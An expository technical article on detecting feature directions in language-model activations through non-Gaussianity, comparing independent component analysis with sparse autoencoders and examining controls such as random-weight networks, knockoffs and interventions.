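Their experiments went much further. With each feature active 10% of the time and effectively unlimited data, searches from random starting points found true directions until m reached roughly d². At d = 64, about m log m independent searches recovered all of them. They suspect there are no false peaks in this range.

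For a related problem with repeated patterns, they also describe a better starting point, which is the direction of a single data point. If that point has 20 active features, its direction has an overlap of about 1/√20 = 0.22 with each of them, compared with about 0.03 for a random direction at d = 1,000. Starting there helps the search when the points are sums of a few features, but in pure noise it only produces a false outlier.

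Kileel and colleagues analyse a different index that corrects for the overlaps. It uses the table of fourth cumulants to find the space spanned by the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ. The score of a direction u is the share of the squared length of uuᵀ that lies in this space. For typical directions and m up to about d²/2, the score is exactly 1 along every ±wᵢ and lower everywhere else. A search can recognise a false peak because it scores below 1, whereas ordinary kurtosis provides no such test. *Subspace power method for symmetric tensor decomposition* (2019) gives an example of a false peak with five components in four dimensions. The method stops working at about d²/2 features, because the space of symmetric d × d matrices has d(d + 1)/2 dimensions, and once the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ span it, every direction scores 1. The table of fourth cumulants also has 10¹² entries at d = 1,000.

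Wein's *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials* (2022) gives evidence that the limit at d² is computational. A fourth-order table can have up to about d³ components and still determine them uniquely, but the known polynomial-time algorithms work only well below d². Wein studied algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the table's entries, a class that includes many standard methods. In a version of the problem where one component is slightly larger than the rest, these algorithms can find that component when m is below d² but not when m is above d². The result does not rule out fast algorithms outside this class, and it concerns only what can be learned from fourth-order information.

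The full distribution of the data determines even more directions. If no source is Gaussian and no two directions lie on the same line, unlimited data determines the directions for any m. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) shows that if one source is allowed to be Gaussian, typical directions can be recovered up to m = d(d − 1)/2, or 499,500 at d = 1,000, and recovery fails once m exceeds this number by more than one. Recovery fails because a Gaussian source affects only the covariance, and with enough other sources, changing their variances can have the same effect as changing the Gaussian source's direction.

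### Features that kurtosis misses

At p = 1/3 the factor (1 − 3p) is zero, so the excess kurtosis is also zero in every direction. Each coefficient then has the 1:4:1 distribution of Marriott's three clusters. Above p = 1/3 the excess kurtosis is negative, so a search for its highest values moves away from the features.

The activation probability p at which kurtosis misses a feature depends on the values the feature takes when active. Qu and colleagues draw these values from a Gaussian instead of setting them to ±1, so each coefficient has excess kurtosis 3(1 − p)/p, which is positive for every p below 1. If an active feature always equals +1, the excess kurtosis is zero at p ≈ 0.21, but skewness still detects the feature because its values form two clusters of unequal size.

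Excess kurtosis along a feature's direction also depends on how strong the feature is relative to the others. If one of the 10,000 features in the second row of the table is half as strong as the rest, the excess kurtosis along its direction is 0.44 instead of 4.2. If it is twice as strong, the excess kurtosis is about 41. A search by kurtosis will therefore find the strongest features first and may never find the weak ones.

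How much a feature stands out depends on how often it and the other features are active. If all features become rarer together, the interference shrinks and each one stands out more. But if only one feature becomes ten times rarer while the rest stay at p = 0.002, its excess kurtosis falls from 4.2 to 0.64, because it contributes less to the projection while the interference stays the same. In this example, a feature would stand out most if it were active about 1.8% of the time. Its variance would then be close to that of the interference, and its excess kurtosis would be about 12.

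The formulas also assume that features are independent. If features tend to occur together, the number active at once varies more, and projections onto random directions have heavier tails than 3/(mp) suggests. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial data with this property. The data has 16,384 features with nearly random directions in 768 dimensions, and about 34 are active at once. Some features are much more common than others, and some can be active only when a more general feature is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog".

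If these features were independent and equally strong, the formulas would give an excess kurtosis of 0.09 along a random direction and 1.0 along a feature's own direction. But the lengths of the artificial activations have a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 5, chosen to match a layer of a real language model. In white data, this much variation in length would raise the average excess kurtosis along random directions to about 0.36. A histogram along a random direction would then look less Gaussian but contain no more information about the features.

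The angles between feature directions matter too. If two related features have directions much less than 60 degrees apart, their peaks may merge. If two features point in opposite directions, like the pairs that Elhage and colleagues observed, they share a line, with one on the positive side and the other on the negative side. A search by kurtosis would return that line once, and someone would have to inspect both ends to find the two features.

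### Finding more directions than dimensions

Standard ICA returns at most d directions because it requires them to be perpendicular after whitening. In superposition, this requirement also distorts the directions it returns. Suppose ICA has already found 500 random feature directions in 1,000 dimensions. The next direction must be perpendicular to all of them, so it is at least 45 degrees from a typical remaining feature. At 45 degrees, only a quarter of the feature's contribution to the fourth cumulant is left.

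One solution is to drop the requirement that the directions be perpendicular and run many independent searches, as Qu and colleagues did. Another is to learn all the directions together, but replace that requirement with a penalty for errors in rebuilding the data from its projections. Le, Karpenko and colleagues did this in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, and their method can learn many more than d directions. They also showed that it formally connects ICA to sparse autoencoders, a link researchers had previously noticed only in experiments.

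A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds activations from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. Bereska and colleagues describe a basic version. For each dictionary entry j, the encoder projects the activation vector x onto a vector eⱼ, adds a constant bⱼ and replaces negative results with zero:

zⱼ = max(0, eⱼ·x + bⱼ).

The decoder adds up the dictionary directions vⱼ, each multiplied by its zⱼ, to give a rebuilt vector x′. Training minimises

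|x − x′|² + λΣ|zⱼ|,

averaged over the data. The first term penalises errors. The second penalises total activity, so the SAE uses an entry only if that entry reduces the error enough to justify its cost.

The activity penalty resembles a projection index. Among projections y with variance 1, the average of |y| is 0.80 for a Gaussian and 0.045 for a feature that is active with probability 0.002, with no interference. A projection with a low average is usually near zero and occasionally far from it, which is one kind of non-Gaussianity. An even split between +1 and −1 has an average of 1, so a search for low averages would avoid the axes of a cube, even though they are its least Gaussian directions. An SAE is likewise suited to sparse features, and its training does not favor other non-Gaussian shapes. Liu and Han found that SAE directions in language models are more non-Gaussian than random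 ones, although the training does not directly optimize for this.

The error term in an SAE helps keep dictionary entries from duplicating each other, as the perpendicular requirement does in ICA. Projection pursuit scores each direction separately, so many searches can end at the same strong feature. In an SAE, a second entry for a feature already in the dictionary does little to reduce the error, while an entry for a missing feature reduces it more. Training therefore tends to spread the entries over different features, even when there are far more entries than dimensions.

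The thresholds bⱼ remove interference only when few enough features are active. Suppose an encoder knows all the true directions and counts a feature as active when its projection exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and 20 active at once, it would produce about four false alarms per input. With 100,000 features in the same 1,000 dimensions and 100 active, it would produce more than 11,000.

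More elaborate decoders search all the features jointly for the smallest set that explains the activation. Shi and colleagues report that such methods can succeed when the dimension is proportional to the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor. A single linear map that can recover every combination needs a dimension close to the square of the number of active features.

An SAE usually starts from random directions. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a problem with this when the activations have a large mean μ. The mean shifts the projection onto each starting direction by a fixed amount, drawn from a distribution close to a Gaussian with variance |μ|²/d. If the shift is much larger than the variation between inputs, the SAE entry for that direction is either always active or never active. Centring the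 data removes the shift, as it does for a histogram.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested several kinds of SAE on their artificial data, where the true directions were known. They used dictionaries of 4,096 entries, fewer than the number of true features, reasoning that the same is true of SAEs for language models. They trained each SAE on 200 million examples. None recovered its share of the features perfectly, even though the data was built from sparse features along fixed directions.

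An SAE could also reconstruct the activations well without learning the features' true directions. One type did this by exploiting the overlaps between features. It chose its active entries one at a time, picking the direction that best matched the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. Another type, trained to reconstruct the data from the first part of its dictionary alone as well as from the whole, had a higher error but matched the true directions best.

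## Measurements on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could check their SAEs against the true feature directions because they had built the data themselves. Nobody knows those directions in a trained language model, so Liu and Han compared histograms instead. In three language models, they measured the excess kurtosis of projections onto random directions, SAE directions and directions found by ICA.

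### Earlier uses of kurtosis

In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a vector of d activations per token, called the residual stream. In theory, its coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights to match gives an equivalent network. In practice, a few coordinates in large models have values up to 20 times larger than those of any other.

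In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) used kurtosis to test whether the coordinates are special. They treated the coordinates of a single token's activation vector as a sample, computed its kurtosis, and averaged it over many tokens. In a model with 200 million parameters and d = 1,280, the average was far above the Gaussian value, but after a random rotation it matched that value almost exactly.

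This test measures how one vector's entries are distributed across the axes, whereas a projection shows many tokens along one direction. A random rotation turns any vector into a randomly oriented vector of the same length, whose entries have an excess kurtosis of about −6/(d + 2), or −0.005 at d = 1,280. Any data would therefore give the Gaussian result after rotation, so that result can't be used to judge whether a histogram of many tokens looks Gaussian.

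Elhage and colleagues suspected that the special coordinates came from Adam, a training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately. A later experiment, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this. It compared two models with 12 million parameters that differed only in their training algorithm. The model trained with Adam reached an excess kurtosis above 100, while the one trained with ordinary gradient descent stayed near zero. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) measures the kurtosis of a single neuron's effects on every token in the vocabulary. A high value means that the neuron strongly affects only a few tokens.

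In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) measured projections of many word embeddings, which represent each word by a fixed vector. They found that ICA directions were far more non-Gaussian than principal components. Many of the ICA directions had a clear meaning. For example, "ferrari" scored high on one direction for cars and another for Italian things.

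They then ran ICA separately on 300-dimensional embeddings of 50,000 words in each of seven languages. When they used translations to pair directions across languages, the ICA directions matched closely, and more closely than principal components did. This is good evidence against false discoveries, because a sampling accident in English should not recur in separately trained Hindi embeddings.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, connected kurtosis with interpretability. They asked GPT-4 to describe what activates a direction, then used a second model to predict the direction's activations on other text from that description. Each direction's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. SAE directions scored highest, although their lead over ICA directions nearly disappeared in the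 later layers of the small model tested. ICA directions scored higher than PCA directions, random directions and the original coordinates.

Across SAE features, kurtosis correlated only weakly with the score (0.24 in the paper's text, 0.15 in a table). Cunningham and colleagues explain the link by superposition, in which a feature's heavy tails stand out against roughly Gaussian interference.

### The ICA Lens experiment

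Liu and Han ran GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base on Pile-10k, a small sample of a large public text collection, and recorded the residual stream at one million randomly chosen token positions in each layer. They divided every activation vector by its length, centred and whitened the data, and ran FastICA with the log-cosh contrast.

For comparison, they drew 32,768 random directions per layer, took the dictionary directions of publicly released SAEs, and projected the unit-length activations onto all these directions. In all three models, random directions stayed close to Gaussian, SAE directions had higher excess kurtosis, and ICA directions had the highest. They are more cautious about the last comparison on the project's web page, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, where they write that ICA directions "typically exceed" those of the SAEs.

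Liu and Han plot the medians for each layer without printing them. They do list the excess kurtosis of 150 randomly sampled ICA components, 50 from each model:

| Model | Median excess kurtosis | Lowest and highest | Pure-noise figure, d²/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 24 | −1.1 and 298 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 17 | 0.2 and 234 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 22 | 0.5 and 268 | at least 3.8 |

The last column gives the excess kurtosis of a million Gaussian noise points projected onto a direction aimed at one of those points. GPT-2 Small has d = 768 and Gemma has d = 2,304. Qwen's component numbers go up to 1,940, so its d is at least 1,941.

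### Random directions and outlying activations

The near-Gaussian histograms along random directions depend on scaling the activations to unit length. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes "massive activations" in the Llama and Qwen model families. These values are often several orders of magnitude larger than usual, and they appear only in the intermediate layers, in a few tokens and a few coordinates.

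Suppose one token in 2,048 has a vector 100 times longer than the rest, and all such vectors point the same way. If a random direction has a typical overlap of 1/√d with that shared direction, the long vectors' projections lie 100 standard deviations from the others, and the excess kurtosis is about 1,400. Dividing every vector by its length moves these projections to about one standard deviation from the centre, where they barely affect the kurtosis.

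Random projections can be non-Gaussian even when activations are standardised. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou) covers 454 model-layer combinations across language, vision, protein and genomic models. It standardises each token's activations and uses a Gaussian formula to predict how many randomly initialised SAE entries will never be active. On some layers the prediction was slightly too high because the projections had heavier tails than a Gaussian, so rare inputs activated entries that the formula had counted as inactive.

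Outlying tokens are different from outlying coordinates, which have a large, nearly constant value on every input and therefore don't raise the kurtosis.

*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) connects heavy tails to the way transformers add each layer's output to the residual stream. It proves that if layers replace their input instead, the excess kurtosis after each layer is bounded by a constant divided by d, a guarantee that standard transformers lack.

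Some compression methods rotate activations to spread large values over many coordinates. These rotations are not always good substitutes for uniformly random ones. With the rotation in *SignRot* (2026), the coordinates of one token with a massive activation clustered around 14.4, with a variance of 0.31. A uniformly random rotation would have made them look like draws from a Gaussian centred on zero.

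### How much of ICA's lead is built in

ICA selects directions for being non-Gaussian, so its top ranking mainly confirms that the search worked. Liu and Han present the result as a check on the fit.

Part of ICA's lead may come from the choice of directions. An ICA component has one direction for reading its score from the activations and another for writing it back. Liu and Han used the reading directions for ICA but the decoder (writing) directions for the SAEs. A reading direction can partly cancel interference from other components, but a writing direction isn't designed to do this.

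They also drew the random directions before whitening, when the largest principal components dominate every projection, whereas ICA searched the whitened data. Whitening can make the lengths unequal again, so projections onto random directions drawn after whitening might have had heavier tails.

The gap between SAE and random directions is more informative, because SAE training favours sparse activity but its objective does not include kurtosis. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the SAEs were trained on so much data. Liu and Han report that each public SAE for Gemma used between 4 and 16 billion training tokens. At 4 billion, the pure-noise figure is about 0.001.

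Image networks show a similar effect without any sparsity penalty. Ricci and colleagues followed the first layer of three such networks during training. The excess kurtosis of the layer's projections began near zero and rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as its edge-detecting filters formed.

### Comparison with pure noise

Of the 50 ICA components sampled from GPT-2 Small, 49 have an excess kurtosis of at least 3, five times the pure-noise figure. In Gemma, six of the 47 components sampled from the residual stream fall below the pure-noise figure of 5.3, but that threshold is probably too high. Liu and Han halved the number of components when a layer failed to converge, and none of these 47 is numbered above 890, so the fits probably kept 1,152 components or fewer. For a search of 1,152 dimensions, the pure-noise figure is 1.3, and only three of the six components fall below it.

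FastICA would also seldom reach these figures in noise, because a single outlier barely changes the log-cosh contrast. But real activations can vary in length after whitening, and a direction aimed at a long vector has a higher kurtosis. In GPT-2 Small, aiming at a token with seven times the average squared length would give a kurtosis of 49 × 0.59, or about 29, which is higher than the median component's.

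A direction aimed at one unusual token would have only one extreme value, but Liu and Han typically found around 20 examples per component that scored more than half as high as the top example. Most components therefore respond to something that recurs, although it could recur within a single document.

The embedding layer is a weaker case because it has only one vector per vocabulary entry, which gives 256,000 points in Gemma and a pure-noise figure of about 21. One sampled component there responds to the word "kick", but its excess kurtosis of 13 is below that figure, so kurtosis alone can't distinguish it from a direction aimed at an arbitrary token.

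Held-out data would settle most of these doubts, but Liu and Han report no held-out kurtosis. They fitted the components and measured their kurtosis on token positions from the same documents. Pile-10k provides more than five million positions per model, so they could have set some documents aside.

They later released new fits. *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2* used all 5,468,216 available positions, which lowers the pure-noise figure to 0.11 but leaves no text from that collection for a held-out test. *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* has all 2,304 components in every layer but still used one million positions, so its pure-noise figure remains 5.3. Neither release lists kurtosis values.

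The sample may also have been too small for ICA to find weaker non-Gaussian directions. One million points is about 1.7d² for GPT-2 Small and only 0.19d² for Gemma, both far below the roughly d⁴ that FastICA needs in the test case of Ricci and colleagues. Language models evidently contain some directions that are much easier to find than the one in that test.

### Convergence failures

FastICA often failed to converge. Under the usual criterion, a fit has converged only when every component has stopped changing. With one million unscaled activations from GPT-2 Small, the fits for only two of the 12 layers met this criterion within the allowed number of iterations. Scaling the activations to unit length raised the number to eight.

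Liu and Han then accepted any layer in which at least 95% of the components had settled, and marked the rest as unstable. This brought the total to ten. They refitted the remaining layers with fewer components. Scaling and the looser rule together reduced the total number of iterations by 21.5% compared with the original procedure.

A search can find a direction that looks non-Gaussian only in the sample. Nine layers of GPT-2 Small met the strict rule with 1,000 scaled activations, and eight did with a million. But 1,000 points in 768 dimensions are far too few to rule out chance as the explanation for the smaller sample's result.

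### Labels for the components

Annotators inspected the 150 sampled components, all of which had converged, to learn what each responds to. For each component, they read the highest-scoring examples, proposed a label, and tested it on sentences that should or should not activate the component. They labeled 127 components with high confidence, eight with medium confidence and seven with low confidence. The other eight remained unclear.

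One component in GPT-2 Small responds to the word "after". It scored −22.4 on "after I finished my homework" and −1.0 on the same phrase with "when" instead of "after". (The sign of an ICA score is arbitrary.) Another responds to discussion of video games. It scored 21.5 on advice about fighting a dragon and 0.2 on a sentence with a similar structure about leaving before dinner.

A second expert wrote new test sentences for the 127 high-confidence labels and judged 121 of the labels supported and six partly supported. These tests are a form of held-out evidence, because the sentences were not used in the fit. However, the second expert saw the original labels, and nobody labelled random directions or principal components by the same procedure, so we can't tell how much of the 85% success rate is due to choosing non-Gaussian directions.

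Of the 150 ICA components in the published list, ten have an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less. Only one of these ten received a high-confidence label, and six were unclear. Among the other 140, 126 received a high-confidence label and two were unclear. Components that are barely non-Gaussian are much harder to label, but the annotators could see each component's kurtosis while they worked, which may have influenced their judgement.

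### Kurtosis and context

High kurtosis often indicates a component that responds to a single word. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text each component needs. They took the component's strongest examples and cut the text down to the last token. They then added earlier tokens one at a time until the component was again among the 15 strongest, with the same sign. The component's effective receptive field is the average number of tokens required, up to a limit of 11.

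The average number of tokens a component needs had a rank correlation with excess kurtosis of between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. For example, the "after" component needs only one token and has an excess kurtosis of 298. A component in Gemma that refers back to one of two recently mentioned alternatives needs 8.6 tokens on average and has an excess kurtosis of 9.8.

Liu and Han suggest that this explains why kurtosis correlates with interpretability scores. A person or a language model can easily recognise a pattern when the same word appears in every example, but may overlook one that depends on a whole paragraph. If so, the correlation partly reflects the limits of the labelling method. Ranking directions by kurtosis will also tend to place word detectors above components that respond to wider context.

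The correlation is only moderate, with clear exceptions. For example, one component in Qwen has an excess kurtosis of 184, but its response did not return within 11 tokens. Its label, given with low confidence, describes a memorised string in computer code.

### Probing and intervention

Two tests from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs, measure how useful a method's features are without relying on kurtosis or human labels. In sparse probing, a simple classifier must recognise a category of text, such as world news, from only a few of the features. The test selects those features using training texts and measures accuracy on held-out texts. ICA's accuracy, averaged over eight data sets and two layers per model, was competitive with that of the public SAEs and consistently better than PCA's.

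The comparison with PCA is more informative because ICA and PCA start from the same whitened data. If they keep the same number of components, their scores differ only by a rotation, so a linear classifier using all the scores would do equally well with either. (Liu and Han split each score into a positive and a negative feature, which complicates this slightly.) ICA's advantage when the classifier uses only a few features therefore suggests that its axes line up better with the categories than PCA's do.

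The other test removes the features most closely associated with one category and measures the effect on classifiers for that category and for others. A good method affects the target classifier but not the others. ICA did better than the public SAEs when the test removed a small or medium number of features. With larger numbers, the SAEs matched ICA and sometimes did better.

Removing the same number of features takes away a larger share of ICA's features than of an SAE's. GPT-2 Small has at most 768 ICA components, or 1,536 features after the split by sign, and 500 features is about a third of that maximum. An SAE has many thousands of features, and each may account for less of the activation. This could explain both ICA's early lead and its later decline. Liu and Han also caution that the test's results can depend on its settings.

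### Overlap with sparse autoencoders

ICA and SAEs find related directions, but seldom the same ones. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the closest SAE decoder direction in the same layer. Among the 50 sampled components of GPT-2 Small, the cosine between the two ranged from 0.10 to 0.75, with a median of 0.44. The figures for the other two models were similar.

The SAE for GPT-2 Small has at least 29,659 directions. If they were random, the closest one to a given component would typically have a cosine of about 0.15, so the weakest match is no better than chance. The median match, with a cosine of 0.44, is far better than chance but still 64 degrees from its component, and the best match is 41 degrees away.

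Superposition would produce partial matches of this kind, because ICA can recover at most d features. The result doesn't show which method is more accurate, because the SAE directions may be wrong too.

The two methods also respond differently to the same text. Liu and Han gave GPT-2 Small a sentence about a woman who stops at a bank to deposit a check and withdraw cash. The strongest SAE features mostly peaked at one token or a short phrase, while one ICA component rose at "bank" and stayed active near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". This component may represent the financial setting as a whole or combine several narrower features that the SAE separates.

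In *Future projects*, Liu and Han propose finding more than d directions by fitting ICA to different collections of text and comparing the directions from each. This would also show which directions recur on new text. Yamagiwa and colleagues made a similar comparison across languages.

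## What a non-Gaussian direction shows about a network's features

A direction can be far from Gaussian without being a feature of the network. An argument from the histogram to the feature needs five premises:

1. Projections of the activations onto most random directions look Gaussian.
2. Projections onto a few directions do not.
3. Sampling error and the search do not explain those exceptions.
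4. Each exceptional direction marks a source that is mixed with others in the activations.
5. That source is a feature that the network represents and uses.

The measurements on language models support the first two premises when the activations have unit length, and mostly support the third. The last two are harder to establish because ICA returns directions even when the data does not consist of independent sources.

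### The case for non-Gaussian directions

A method for choosing directions should not depend on arbitrary coordinates. Suppose a layer outputs a vector x, and the next layer uses x only to compute Wx, where W is a weight matrix. For any invertible matrix M, replacing x with Mx and W with WM⁻¹ would leave the network's behavior unchanged. However, the coordinate axes would correspond to different quantities, and so would the principal components if M stretches the space. Whitening removes this difference, apart from a rotation or reflection, so a search for non-Gaussian directions could find the same scores on the same tokens in both versions.

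Non-Gaussianity thus depends on the activations and not on the axes used to describe them, which is the best reason to expect it to find features that variance misses. Scaling the activations to unit length weakens this argument, because the result then depends on any stretching that came before. This expectation also fits the theory that mixing independent sources hides the shapes of their distributions, and the finding that SAE directions are less Gaussian than random ones.

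However, the activations depend on the text as well as the network. Liu and Han found a component in Gemma that responds to Turkish. The same direction might show two large clusters and a negative excess kurtosis in a collection of text that was half Turkish, and might not stand out at all in a collection without any Turkish.

### Networks with random weights

Word frequencies alone can produce non-Gaussian directions. Suppose an untrained network gives every word a random vector of length √d. A word that makes up one token in 1,000 projects to √d along its own direction, while the other words, if they are all rare, project to values that resemble standard Gaussian draws. At d = 1,000, the excess kurtosis along that direction is about 250, roughly ten times the median for the ICA components sampled from GPT-2 Small. The direction does mark a source, a word in the text, but the network has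 learned nothing about that word.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights as a control. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparent responses.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of versions of those models with random weights. A language model described what activates each SAE entry, then used the description to judge which highlighted tokens really activated it. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions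 scored lower in the smallest.

Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector each time it appeared. The SAE entries therefore needed a consistent link between tokens and vectors to be interpretable, but they did not need a trained network.

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. The input x may already be a mixture of sparse sources z, so that x = Dz. Random weights W would preserve this structure, because Wx = (WD)z is a mixture of the same sources along new directions. Random layers may also create sparsity. For example, a standard Gaussian value passed through a ReLU has an excess kurtosis of about 2.4. In small experiments, SAEs needed fewer active entries to reconstruct word vectors after a random two-layer network had transformed them. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

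Replies in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* mostly blamed the scoring. One commenter argued that SAEs trained on random networks still find entries that respond to a single token, and that these are the easiest to describe. The thread also quotes a description of a similar control that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. Many entries responded to single tokens such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

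Another measurement by Heap and colleagues, of how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens, supports this reply. The spread grew with depth in trained networks but stayed low in random ones. They claim only that a high average score is not evidence of learned features, not that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks.

The same concern applies to ICA. Of the 150 components that Liu and Han's annotators inspected, 54 responded mainly to the identity of a word, which a direction in an untrained network can also do. Components that depend on more context are better evidence of learning. One in GPT-2 Small, for example, responds when an earlier section header is repeated, and depends on 7.7 tokens of context on average. Liu and Han fitted ICA only to trained models. Fitting it to the same models with random weights would show how much of the non-Gaussianity comes from training.

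### Knockoffs and false discoveries

A researcher who compares thousands of SAE entries with a property of the text will find some matches by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the variables under test. The copies have the same correlations as the originals, but the procedure generates them without using the property of interest.

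Enkhbayar took the 512 most active entries of an SAE for the smallest Pythia model and recorded their activations on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. He then fitted one classifier to the entries and their knockoffs together. For each entry j, he computed

Wⱼ = |weight of entry j| − |weight of its knockoff|.

If an entry adds no information about the label beyond the other entries, its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of entries with W below −t is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant ones lie above t. The procedure chooses the smallest t for which

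(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

This gave a threshold of 0.158 and selected 129 entries, so at most 11 entries had a W of −0.158 or lower. If the assumptions hold, on average no more than 10% of the entries the procedure selects are false discoveries.

The 10% guarantee is only approximate because it assumes that the knockoffs match the joint distribution of the original entries. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian with the same covariances, which cannot fully match SAE entries because they are never negative and are often exactly zero.

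Enkhbayar also describes the 383 rejected entries as noise or spurious correlations, but rejection does not establish this. An entry that detects legal language could be a genuine feature and still be unrelated to whether a film review is positive. The test measures only an entry's association with the labels, so, as Enkhbayar acknowledges, selection does not show that the network uses the entry.

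### Whether the network uses a direction

A network can carry information that it never uses. If the later layers' weights cancel out a direction, the histogram of activations along it can have any shape without affecting the output. To find out whether a direction matters, researchers have to change the activations along it and observe how the output changes. Liu and Han's removal test doesn't show this, because it measured the effect on classifiers trained to read the activations, not on the model's text.

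Even interventions can give misleading results. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so a direction can matter even if removing it has no visible effect. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, an intervention can also change the output as intended and still give a false picture of how the network works.

A direction can pass both a statistical test for non-Gaussianity and an intervention test even if the network does not use the information that varies along it. Suppose the activity along a direction a depends on the topic of the text but does not affect later layers. Activity along a perpendicular direction b does affect later layers, but it never changes on ordinary text. Let v = (a + b)/√2. The projection onto v has the same excess kurtosis as the projection onto a, because b contributes only a constant, so v passes the statistical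 test if a does. If two texts differ by Δ along a, copying the projection onto v from one to the other shifts the activation by Δ/2 along both a and b. The shift along b changes the output, so v also passes the intervention test. Changing the activity along a and b separately would show that only b affects the output.

An intervention is more convincing if it also tests how its effect comes about. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied a pair of SAE entries near the end of Gemma 2 2B. The entries lie largely along directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing the information along them lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, making them more certain. The effect shrank substantially when the researchers held constant the factor by which the model rescales its activations before predicting. This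 suggests that the model adjusts its confidence through that factor.

### Features that look Gaussian

Sun and colleagues call an SAE entry dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether dense entries are artifacts of SAE training, they removed the directions of these entries from the activations and trained a new SAE. The new SAE learned far fewer dense entries, which suggests that dense entries reflect something in the activations.

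Many dense SAE entries track quantities that are always relevant, such as the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. They often come in pairs with opposite directions, because an entry cannot be negative and the SAE needs two entries to cover both directions along a line.

A search for heavy tails would probably miss a feature such as position within a text of fixed length, which is uniformly distributed and has an excess kurtosis of −1.2. If position accounts for half the variance along its direction and Gaussian interference for the rest, the excess kurtosis along that direction is only −0.3. No index of non-Gaussianity would detect a continuous feature whose own values are Gaussian. Sparse features can also have zero excess kurtosis, but other statistics can still detect them.

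Some dense directions have no fixed meaning. One pair of entries seemed to distinguish facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the activations toward one side or the other and asked a language model which side's examples the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the language model was unsure in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, but in 53–80% when they came from elsewhere. These directions affect the output, but labels based on their strongest examples across many texts would be misleading.

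### Features that need more than one direction

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if it cannot be split into lower-dimensional features that are independent or never occur together. Its best-known examples are the days of the week and the months of the year, which language models arrange in order around circles.

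Suppose a network represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle, and all seven are equally common. The excess kurtosis is then −1.5 along every direction in the circle's plane. If only one token in 100 is a day and the activation in that plane is otherwise zero, the excess kurtosis is 147 along every direction. In both cases, all moments up to the sixth are the same in every direction. A search could easily find the plane, but sampling error would largely determine which two perpendicular directions ICA returned, and neither would have a meaning of its own. A scatter plot of the two projections would show the circle.

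Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that geometric arrangements of features, such as circles, may be common, and that researchers noticed circles first because they are easy to draw. If so, even a perfect list of features would leave out how their directions relate to each other. The post also suggests that SAEs might succeed merely because activations form clusters. Activations for sentences about blue boats lie near those for sentences about other blue things and about other boats, but these clusters could be a by-product of some other organisation.

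### Realist and instrumentalist readings

A realist would treat a feature direction as a fact about the network that a method either finds or misses, while an instrumentalist would treat it as a useful summary of the activations for a particular index and body of text, to which other summaries may be just as good an alternative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* associates the search for a single true explanation with scientific realism and favours a pragmatic view, in which explanations are useful models for prediction and control.

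Different methods can disagree even about simple data. Suppose a network represents objects that are red or blue and square or round, with all four combinations equally common, and places them at the corners of a square with colour along one axis and shape along the other. The axes are the least Gaussian directions, as they are for the corners of a cube, so ICA would return colour and shape. An SAE would tend to learn one entry for each corner, such as "red square", because it could then rebuild each object from one active entry instead of two. If later layers read colour and shape separately, ICA's description is closer to what the network does, but the activations alone don't show how later layers read them. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes this objection to any method that decomposes each layer's activations in isolation.

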